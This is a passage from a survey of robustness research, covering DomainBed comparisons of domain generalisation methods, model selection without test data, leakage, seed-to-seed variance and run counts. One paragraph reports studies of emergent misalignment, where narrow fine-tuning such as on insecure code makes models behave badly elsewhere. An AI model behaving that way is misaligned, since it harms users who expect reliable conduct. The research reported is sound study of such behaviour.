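More recent formal proposals have not produced a common definition. Ge and colleagues and Aaronson and colleagues work from a single training distribution and rely on simplicity or sparsity instead of several domains. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still define distribution shift inconsistently in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Some compare sequences of states and actions, some how often the agent visits each state, and others compare training data with data from deployment.

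Wibowo and colleagues propose naming which of five parts of the process has changed: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, or the reward. They also propose stating whether the change comes between training and use, during use, or both. In the published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best for every change. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its actions are carried out.

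Like Farquhar and Gal's template, this makes robustness claims more precise but sets no maximum error. It also does not identify the source of a shift when nobody knows what changed. A researcher still needs one of the targets below to decide whether an agent has succeeded.

| Definition | What it takes as given | What it calls success | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-domain risk | The set of all domains that count | A low error in the worst of them | One extreme domain can decide the result, and the training data may contain nothing like it |
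| Average risk | Training and test domains come at random from the same distribution | A low expected error in a new domain | It can hide very poor results in some domains, and a few domains give a poor estimate |
| Quantile risk | The same distribution of domains, and a share $\alpha$ | An error below some level in a share $\alpha$ of domains | It ignores how bad the remaining domains are, and a high $\alpha$ takes many domains to check |
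| Invariance, as in IRM | Known domain labels, and training domains varied enough to expose unstable features | One classifier is the best possible in every domain | With too few domains unstable features pass, the practical penalty can accept the wrong rule, and invariant rules can still differ in risk |
| Learnability, as Ye and colleagues define it | An expansion function $s$ that holds for all informative features | A small gap between the worst risk overall and the worst risk in training | $s$ depends on unseen domains, and a steep $s$ makes the guarantee useless |

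## Whether specialised methods beat ordinary training under equal conditions

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for domain generalisation, including IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected published results for more than thirty. The papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so a higher score did not show that a method was better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing methods trained under the same conditions.

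### The DomainBed study

The first version of DomainBed compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Four of these (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) train the network to produce features with the same distribution in every training domain. CORAL, for instance, matches the features' means and covariances. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates the move to a new domain during training.

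All seven datasets contain images. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial variants of the handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet combine several visual styles, VLCS combines photos from four older collections, and Terra Incognita has photos of wild animals from cameras at different locations. For each method and dataset, the experiment went as follows:

1. Set one domain aside for testing and train on the others.
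2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection method and measure its accuracy in the test domain.
4. Do the same with every other domain as the test domain, and average the results.
5. Run the whole study three times, each time with new random settings, initial weights and data splits.

This required training 45,900 networks. Drawing new settings each time matters because a method could otherwise win through a lucky search.

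ERM beat the best published average on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one: 98.0% against 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. But the conditions were not equal, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the ResNet-18 network, while DomainBed used the larger ResNet-50. DomainBed also used strong data augmentation, training on copies of the images with randomly changed crops and colours, some of them in grey. Turning some images grey probably helps with sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that the older methods might also have improved with these advantages.

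DomainBed compared the methods under equal conditions, and their scores were nearly the same. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst, Group DRO, 65.5%. IRM averaged 66.0%.

### Choosing a model without data from the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, one picks the network that does best on held-out data from the distribution on which it will be used. In domain generalisation there are no such data, so picking a network is harder, and any method of doing so assumes something about the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three such methods.

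*Training-domain validation* holds back a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the network that is most accurate on the held-back data. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.

*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains a separate network for each training domain, using only the other training domains, and measures its accuracy on the one left out. It then retrains on all the training domains with the settings that had the best average accuracy. Like the average risk in the previous section, this method assumes that domains are drawn at random from one distribution.

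*Oracle selection* uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, but included it to show how much better selection could be. They allowed only one evaluation on the test domain for each of the 20 settings, at the end of training.

The choice of selection method made more difference than the choice of training method:

| Accuracy (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
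|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Best specialised method, all seven | 67.2 (CORAL) | 64.7 (MMD) | 69.4 (MMD) |
| ERM, without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| ERM on Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM on Colored MNIST | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM's average falls from 67.0% to 63.8% when a whole domain is held out for validation, and most of that drop comes from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial network trains on a single domain, from which it cannot learn that colour is unreliable. Settings that look good in such a trial may not suit the final network.

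IRM has a large advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST with oracle selection and none with training-domain validation. Colour predicts the label well in the training domains, so a network that relies on it scores higher there than one that ignores it, as happened in the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. Training-domain validation therefore tends to reject the better rule, which ignores colour, even when IRM finds it.

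In-domain accuracy can also be misleading when choosing between architectures. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six networks to classify photos of faces as male or female. Hair colour was linked to the label in training, but not in the same way in testing. The network with the highest in-domain accuracy (99.8%) scored 24.2% in the test, while the one with the lowest (98.7%) scored 33.7%, the second-best result. The in-domain scores were only about a point apart, so they were of very little help in choosing a network.

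Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its inventors also specify how to choose its settings. Many methods have settings that are hard to choose without test data. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) point out in *SAND-mask* that IRM and some related methods start with a small penalty and raise it sharply at some step of training, and that nobody has a sound way to choose this step without a representative test set. Their method adjusts itself during training instead. They report a significant improvement on Colored MNIST, but only "competitive" results on the other datasets.

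The problem is still open. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 51 saved checkpoints from each of 540 DomainBed runs. The researchers fixed two parts of their selection rule on PACS before turning to the other datasets, but they did not fix the way of combining scores beforehand, so they label some of their comparisons exploratory.

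### Test information that leaks in anyway

Even a comparison that treats all methods alike can measure the wrong thing if information about the test domain has leaked into training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined two possible leaks in the DomainBed procedure.

DomainBed's ResNet-50 is pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos, and several of the test domains also consist of photos. To see how much the results depend on this pretraining, Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network on the training domains, with linear probing, which updates only its last layer. On Office-Home, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, linear probing did about as well as fine-tuning when the test domain was photos (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse when it was sketches (45.9% against 77.1%),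 which look least like ImageNet. So where the test images resemble ImageNet, accuracy seems to come mostly from pretraining, and a method could score well just by preserving more of what the network learned there.

Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses the images without their labels. With weights from one such method, MoCo-v2, accuracy on Office-Home fell to 43.4% for linear probing and 57.3% for fine-tuning. They take the reversal, with fine-tuning now ahead, as a sign of less leakage. This is plausible, but features learned without labels may instead be less suited to a linear classifier. The network was also still trained on the ImageNet photos.

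The second leak is oracle selection, which can occur even under DomainBed's rules because researchers can look at test results before deciding which range of settings the random search will cover. Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test domain gained between 0.07 and 1.26 points across four groups of domains from two datasets. These gains are small, but many of the improvements that papers report are also small. When the same settings had to be used for three test domains at once, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%, so Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained network on several domains.

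They then reran ten methods with self-supervised weights and, on the two datasets that had enough domains, with two test domains at a time. Here are the averages over five datasets for eight of them, with ranks out of ten in brackets:

| Method | Old procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
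| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

Fishr and SagNet beat ERM under the old procedure but not under the new one. RSC, which Yu and colleagues compare to dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), rises from below ERM to second place.

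However, leakage doesn't explain all of these changes. MMD was last under the old procedure largely because it scored 23.4% on DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9%. Under the new procedure both scored 39.3%, but Yu and colleagues had also trained for longer on DomainNet and changed MMD's range of settings, because otherwise its training loss did not fall. In the last column, which uses a vision transformer (ViT, a newer type of network), the methods ranked second to seventh scored between 71.6% and 72.0%, so their order means little.

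SWAD's lead is more convincing. It beats ERM by 3.3 points in each of the first two columns and by 2.0 in the third, and it also came first when Yu and colleagues trained networks from scratch.

### Methods that later beat ERM

Several methods published after 2020, including SWAD, beat DomainBed's ERM on DomainBed's datasets. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists results with a ResNet-50 on the five datasets other than the two MNIST variants. ERM averages 64.2%, MIRO 65.9%, SWAD 66.9%, DiWA 68.0%, and a combination of MIRO and SWAD 68.1%. These gains are several times larger than any in the original DomainBed study.

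But none of these methods looks for a relation that stays the same across domains. SWAD averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, DiWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained network. Adding CORAL, which does compare domains, to SWAD raises the average only from 66.9% to 67.3%. So the later results show that some methods can beat ERM as run in DomainBed, but they provide little support for the invariance methods that DomainBed was built to test.

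Teterwak and colleagues also asked whether earlier comparisons had been fair to ERM. DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate and a few similar settings, but stopped training after a fixed number of steps and never trained on the validation data. Their version, ERM++, trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then retrains for the same length of time on all the data, including the validation set. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new last layer alone at first, and averages the weights over the course of training. Its average accuracy is 68.9%, higher than all the methods above. Adding MIRO raises this to 69.4%, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with the 1.7 points MIRO added to the old ERM.

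Whether this counts as a win for ordinary training depends on what "ordinary" means. ERM++ still minimises the average error on the pooled examples and ignores which domain they came from. But its score drops to 65.9% without weight averaging, which is also the main idea behind SWAD. If SWAD counts as a specialised method, then much of the advantage of ERM++ also comes from a specialised technique.

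The comparison also favours ERM++ because Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of starting weights for ResNet-50 by the accuracy they led to in the test domains, and used the best. This mild form of oracle selection matters because accuracy on ImageNet would have been a poor guide. One set with 80.4% on ImageNet led to only 62.3% on the DomainBed datasets, while the standard weights, with 76.1% on ImageNet, led to 66.6%. With the standard weights, the full version of ERM++ reaches 67.6%, above SWAD but slightly below DiWA.

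Tuning budgets also differed. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA needs 60 searches over settings and 15 times as much computation as a shortened ERM++, which needs only two searches. The shortened ERM++ still reaches 68.4%, compared with 68.0% for DiWA. DiWA beats the old ERM by nearly four points, but the amount of tuning it needs makes it hard to recommend to a hospital.

### Whether the datasets suit the methods

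Defenders of the invariance methods can reply that DomainBed mostly doesn't test the problem IRM targets, which is spurious features whose relation to the label changes between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that only Colored MNIST has a change of this kind. In the other six datasets, the images look different from one domain to the next, but a drawing of a dog is still labelled as a dog.

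*OoD-Bench* (2021) supports this reply with measurements. It distinguishes two kinds of shift. As *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes them, *diversity shift* means that test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, and *correlation shift* means that spurious correlations from training change or reverse. Most existing datasets are dominated by one kind or the other, and most methods do not handle both equally well.

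The reply is right that DomainBed's average doesn't refute the idea behind IRM, since six of its seven datasets lack the kind of shift IRM was designed to handle. But the results on Colored MNIST don't show that IRM is useful in practice. That dataset has exactly the shift for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM, yet IRM had a large advantage over ERM only when the model was selected with test labels. With training-domain validation it had no advantage, and with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation it was two points ahead, but its accuracy of 36.3% was worse than guessing. To show that IRM is useful in practice, its defenders would need a dataset with the right shift and a way to choose the settings without seeing the test domain.

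### Comparisons with newer pretrained networks

With networks pretrained on web data, several specialised methods clearly beat plain ERM, but plain ERM has become a much weaker baseline. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared methods that start from CLIP, a network that matches images with texts. CLIP can classify images without further training by picking the class name whose representation is closest to that of the image. Used this way, it was 71.5% accurate across five DomainBed datasets. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered accuracy to 65.5%, and fine-tuning with CORAL to 65.0%. The best method, CLIPood, reached 78.1%.

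Most of the successful methods keep the network close to its pretrained state. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and MIRO, which reached 75.0%, preserves the original features. The 12.6-point gap between CLIPood and ERM therefore largely reflects the damage that careless fine-tuning does. The tuning was also unequal, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended.

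They also split the test images by how well CLIP matched each image with its correct label before fine-tuning. On the well-matched images, CLIPood was 84.7% accurate and ERM 71.1%. On the poorly matched images, CLIPood was 57.1% accurate and ERM 47.0%, while a network also trained on labelled data from the test domain reached 75.8%. The older combination of MIRO with simple weight averaging reached 57.2% on these poorly matched images, so CLIPood's lead over it came entirely from the well-matched ones.

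With a vision transformer, too, careful ordinary training scores well above plain ERM. In the ERM++ study, plain ERM averaged 61.1% and the specialised method MIRO averaged 73.7%. ERM++, a more carefully trained version of ERM, averaged 76.9% when it started from CLIP's weights and 78.6% when it started from those of DINOv2, a network pretrained on images alone.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP performs worse after training with DANN than after regular fine-tuning. On the test sets furthest from the training data, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that specialised techniques "remain essential" even with stronger networks, and reports a gain of 8.4 points over CLIP without fine-tuning. But that gain includes whatever careful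 ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved, so it does not show whether the specialised techniques add anything further.

Some older datasets have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on PACS using features from several pretrained networks. With the largest CLIP network, pooled ERM was 98.6% accurate, compared with 85.7% for ERM in DomainBed. The paper's method, which also gives the classifier information about the domain, beat ERM in most cases, but with a mid-sized CLIP network it raised accuracy only from 96.70% to 96.79%.

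Weak baselines still appear. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets, but its ERM baseline scores only 62.2% on PACS because all its methods keep the pretrained network frozen. Freezing the network isolates the effect of the training objective, which is a legitimate aim, but it also puts ERM at a large disadvantage. Yu and colleagues got 67.3% on PACS with a linear probe and 85.3% with fine-tuning. The gain might disappear if both methods could train the whole network.

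*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the type of network for which Yu and colleagues reported leakage. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) is stricter. It reruns DomainBed's own ERM instead of copying scores from other papers, and it does not use test-domain data to choose a checkpoint.

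*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to DomainBed for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random combinations of settings, chose the best by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more seeds. They conclude that under fair comparison the specialised methods offer only "marginal" gains over ERM.

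Their own results look better for the specialised methods than that. The table shows the accuracy for each task with all available inputs:

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
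| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, and the best method changes from task to task. For example, MBCD was best on kitchen videos with two of the input combinations but came last on motor faults, below ERM. Yet three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training domains. Eight of these comparisons used the same two video datasets with different inputs, so they are not independent, but this is still a better record than any method had in DomainBed.

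MOOSA's lead over ERM ranges from 1.0 point on sentiment to 8.3 points on motor faults. Dong and colleagues' main tables give averages over three seeds but not the spread, so it is unclear which of the smaller leads would recur if the networks were retrained.

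## How much results change when training is rerun

Two runs of the same training procedure with different random seeds usually produce models with nearly the same in-domain accuracy. The models often perform differently on shifted data, and the gap can be larger than the gains that papers report for new methods.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The red pixel is an extreme case, because the initial weights may determine whether a network learns the intended rule or the XOR rule.

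In the pneumonia study, by contrast, recognising the hospital improved accuracy on the training distribution, so we would expect every rerun to learn to do so. When a shortcut and the intended rule do equally well, some runs may learn one and some the other. Rerunning training therefore helps identify the cause of a failure. If all the runs fail in the same way, the cause is probably the data or the training method, and if only some of them fail, chance plays a part.

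### One hundred runs of BERT

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

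On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and his co-authors then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts such as answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where it fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Guessing would give 50%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

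Scores varied much less on passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers" followed by "the senators helped the managers", where no run scored above 4%. A researcher with a single run would have correctly concluded that BERT fails on passives, but could have reached almost any conclusion about swapped subjects and objects.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later supporting evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that did well on these pairs and the runs that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

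### Images and medical models

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from one checkpoint. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across runs, in per cent. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and the other shifted images are ImageNet photos with a strong artificial distortion.

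| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

How much accuracy varies between training runs depends on the type of shift. For a ResNet-50, a one-point gain in a single run would be good evidence of improvement on ObjectNet but almost no evidence on pixelated images. The larger network's accuracy varied less on pixelated images but more when the contrast changed, so using a larger network did not consistently reduce the variation. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of which runs would handle the distortions well.

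The medical evidence is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The AUC varied more between runs on these images than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of images (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions also seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. But sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.03. With four tests, at least one value that low would turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

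Small test sets can make reruns look more different than they are. If two models have the same true accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs, one can score higher on a finite test set by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two BERT models on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was only 0.21. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. The variation on HANS must be mostly real too, because even a test with 100 sentence pairs would add at most 5 points of sampling noise, well short of 12.

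### Swings within a single run

Results can also depend on when training stops. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with up to 30 billion parameters on small numbers of examples and tested them on the same kind of HANS pairs. They tracked a 13-billion-parameter model during training on each of three random samples of 128 examples. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed greatly after about 75 steps. Stopping such a run slightly earlier or later could have changed the conclusion about whether the model generalises.

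The choice of checkpoint also affected their comparison between model sizes. When they picked checkpoints by in-domain accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they picked by accuracy on HANS, smaller models did well too. Selecting on HANS accuracy is oracle selection, but it took very few labels. Over the course of training, accuracy on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set. Fifty pairs were enough because the good and bad checkpoints differed so much in accuracy. The standard error of a score on 50 pairs can be as large as 7 points, which is too large to choose between checkpoints that differ by two or three points.

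### Reasoning models and the noise of evaluation

Large language models add another source of randomness. A model usually picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same trained model can get a different score each time it is evaluated. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. Scores varied most on two sets of competition problems, AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 problems. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points. Running the evaluation on different hardware changed scores by up to 8 points.

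They then re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions, testing each model ten times on the small test sets. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning on several benchmarks. In the new evaluation, the starting model solved 28.7% of the AIME'24 problems and the three Open-RS models solved 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain is less than one standard error. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, solved 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, so randomness in the evaluation is unlikely to explain it.

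But Hochlehnert and colleagues had one released model for each training method and did not retrain any of them. Their result for DeepScaleR therefore shows that this particular model is better than its starting point, but not that rerunning the method would produce the same gain.

### Retraining large language models

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models with equivalent test loss can behave very differently, so we should expect underspecification in language models too. Studies that retrain such models find anything from large differences between runs to almost none.

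Some of the differences are big enough to reverse a conclusion. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. The model lost no accuracy with one seed, lost 11% with another, and collapsed with a third. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed.

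Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, only two showed the effect consistently across seeds. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence against such variation. It varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions to one narrow task, and found no strong run with a similar or lower training loss that was better aligned. There may be few such solutions, or changing the schedule may be a poor way to find them.

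In more typical cases, results vary by a few points. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve small language models, reports standard deviations of mostly one to three points across three training seeds. For code, one agent's models scored 63.9% on average with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, while the original model scored 65.0%, so these results don't show whether the agent made the model better or worse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error people usually quote.

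Other studies found much less variation between runs. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three runs of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for a model that locates items on a computer screen. The runs differed by at most 0.9 points in-domain, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside tests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its score on a set of science questions from 41.8% to 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. Dozens of reruns aren't needed to confirm a gain so much larger than the spread.

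Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, though. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95% confidence interval from about half to more than six times the estimate. The runs in *WinDOM* are therefore compatible with a true standard deviation of around 2 points on the outside tests. They also all started from the same checkpoint.

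### Rerunning the pretraining

McCoy and his co-authors suspected that their models would have varied even more if they had repeated BERT's pretraining as well. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this idea on networks small enough to pretrain 278 times. The pretraining data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code. The networks then learned a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test examples mixed the two groups.

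The 278 networks had final pretraining losses within 5% of each other, and their median in-domain accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%. Their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 reached 30%. Two of those 15 were among the tenth of networks with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks near the boundary between success and failure. So 14 fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint can give similar results, while runs from another checkpoint may give quite different ones.

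The cause seems to be how a network represents the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, giving networks the true coordinates raised OOD accuracy from 17% to 90%, while giving them shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Training two poor networks to copy the internal representation of a good one raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while training them to copy its outputs left their accuracy at about 7%. Two networks can therefore give almost the same answers during pretraining and still differ in what they can learn later.

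It is unclear how much of this applies to large models, because the only real language models in the study were very small Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size was available in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts that they had only seen separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller models and from 30% to 54% for the larger ones, so the spread did not shrink with size.

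### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and that we train each of two methods $n$ times. The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If a method's score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ points and each method is run three times, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 4.1 points. A measured gain of 3 points is then little evidence of a better method, because two identical methods would differ by at least that much in 46% of such comparisons.

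For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 8.0 points here. To detect a true gain of $\delta$ with a probability of 80% (the *power* of the test), $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors above this threshold. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for a 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
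|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 99 | 44 | 16 |
| 12 points, as for BERT on HANS | 566 | 252 | 91 |

A standard deviation of 5 points is plausible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports about that much variation between its own training runs and derives the same numbers of runs.

Even DomainBed repeated its sweeps only three times. With three runs per method, the chance of detecting a true 3-point gain is only about 11%. Any such gain that reaches significance must measure at least 8 points, nearly three times its true size. These figures treat $\sigma$ as known. If researchers instead estimate a $\sigma$ of 5 points from the same six runs, the threshold rises to 11.3 points.

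Picking the best run makes comparisons even less reliable. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, the best of five runs is on average 5.8 points above the mean, so a useless method can appear to beat a baseline that was trained once. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that rankings can be unstable even when results are averaged. They ran five OOD detection methods 1,000 times each, with new random seeds and new choices of which classes to leave out of training. They then repeatedly drew five results per method and recorded which method had the best average. Three of the five methods had a substantial chance of winning.

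An average can also be the wrong summary. If 5% of runs generalise and the rest fail, as in the experiment with the cities, the mean describes hardly any of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to drop the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons less sensitive to outliers, but it would discard all the successful runs in that experiment, and it would also hide the failures of a method that fails badly one time in ten. In such cases, a plot of all the runs, or the share that reach a required accuracy, is more informative.

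### Cheaper alternatives

Comparing two methods with 44 runs each takes 88 training runs. This is feasible with BERT, but nobody will pretrain a frontier model 88 times to check a 3-point gain. Most users don't need to know about reruns if the developer claims only that the trained model is good. A hospital that buys the model needs to test that model, and the results of other runs don't matter to it. But researchers who recommend a training method are making a claim about runs that other people have yet to do.

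The most useful way to reduce the number of runs is to train both methods with the same seeds and compare them pair by pair. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of $r$ across seeds, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-r$. With $r = 0.8$, about 9 pairs can replace the 44 runs per method. For example, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a new method beat GRPO on a set of mathematics benchmarks by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three shared seeds. The standard error of the average gain is 0.1 points when computed from the pairs, compared with 0.4 if the runs are treated as unrelated.

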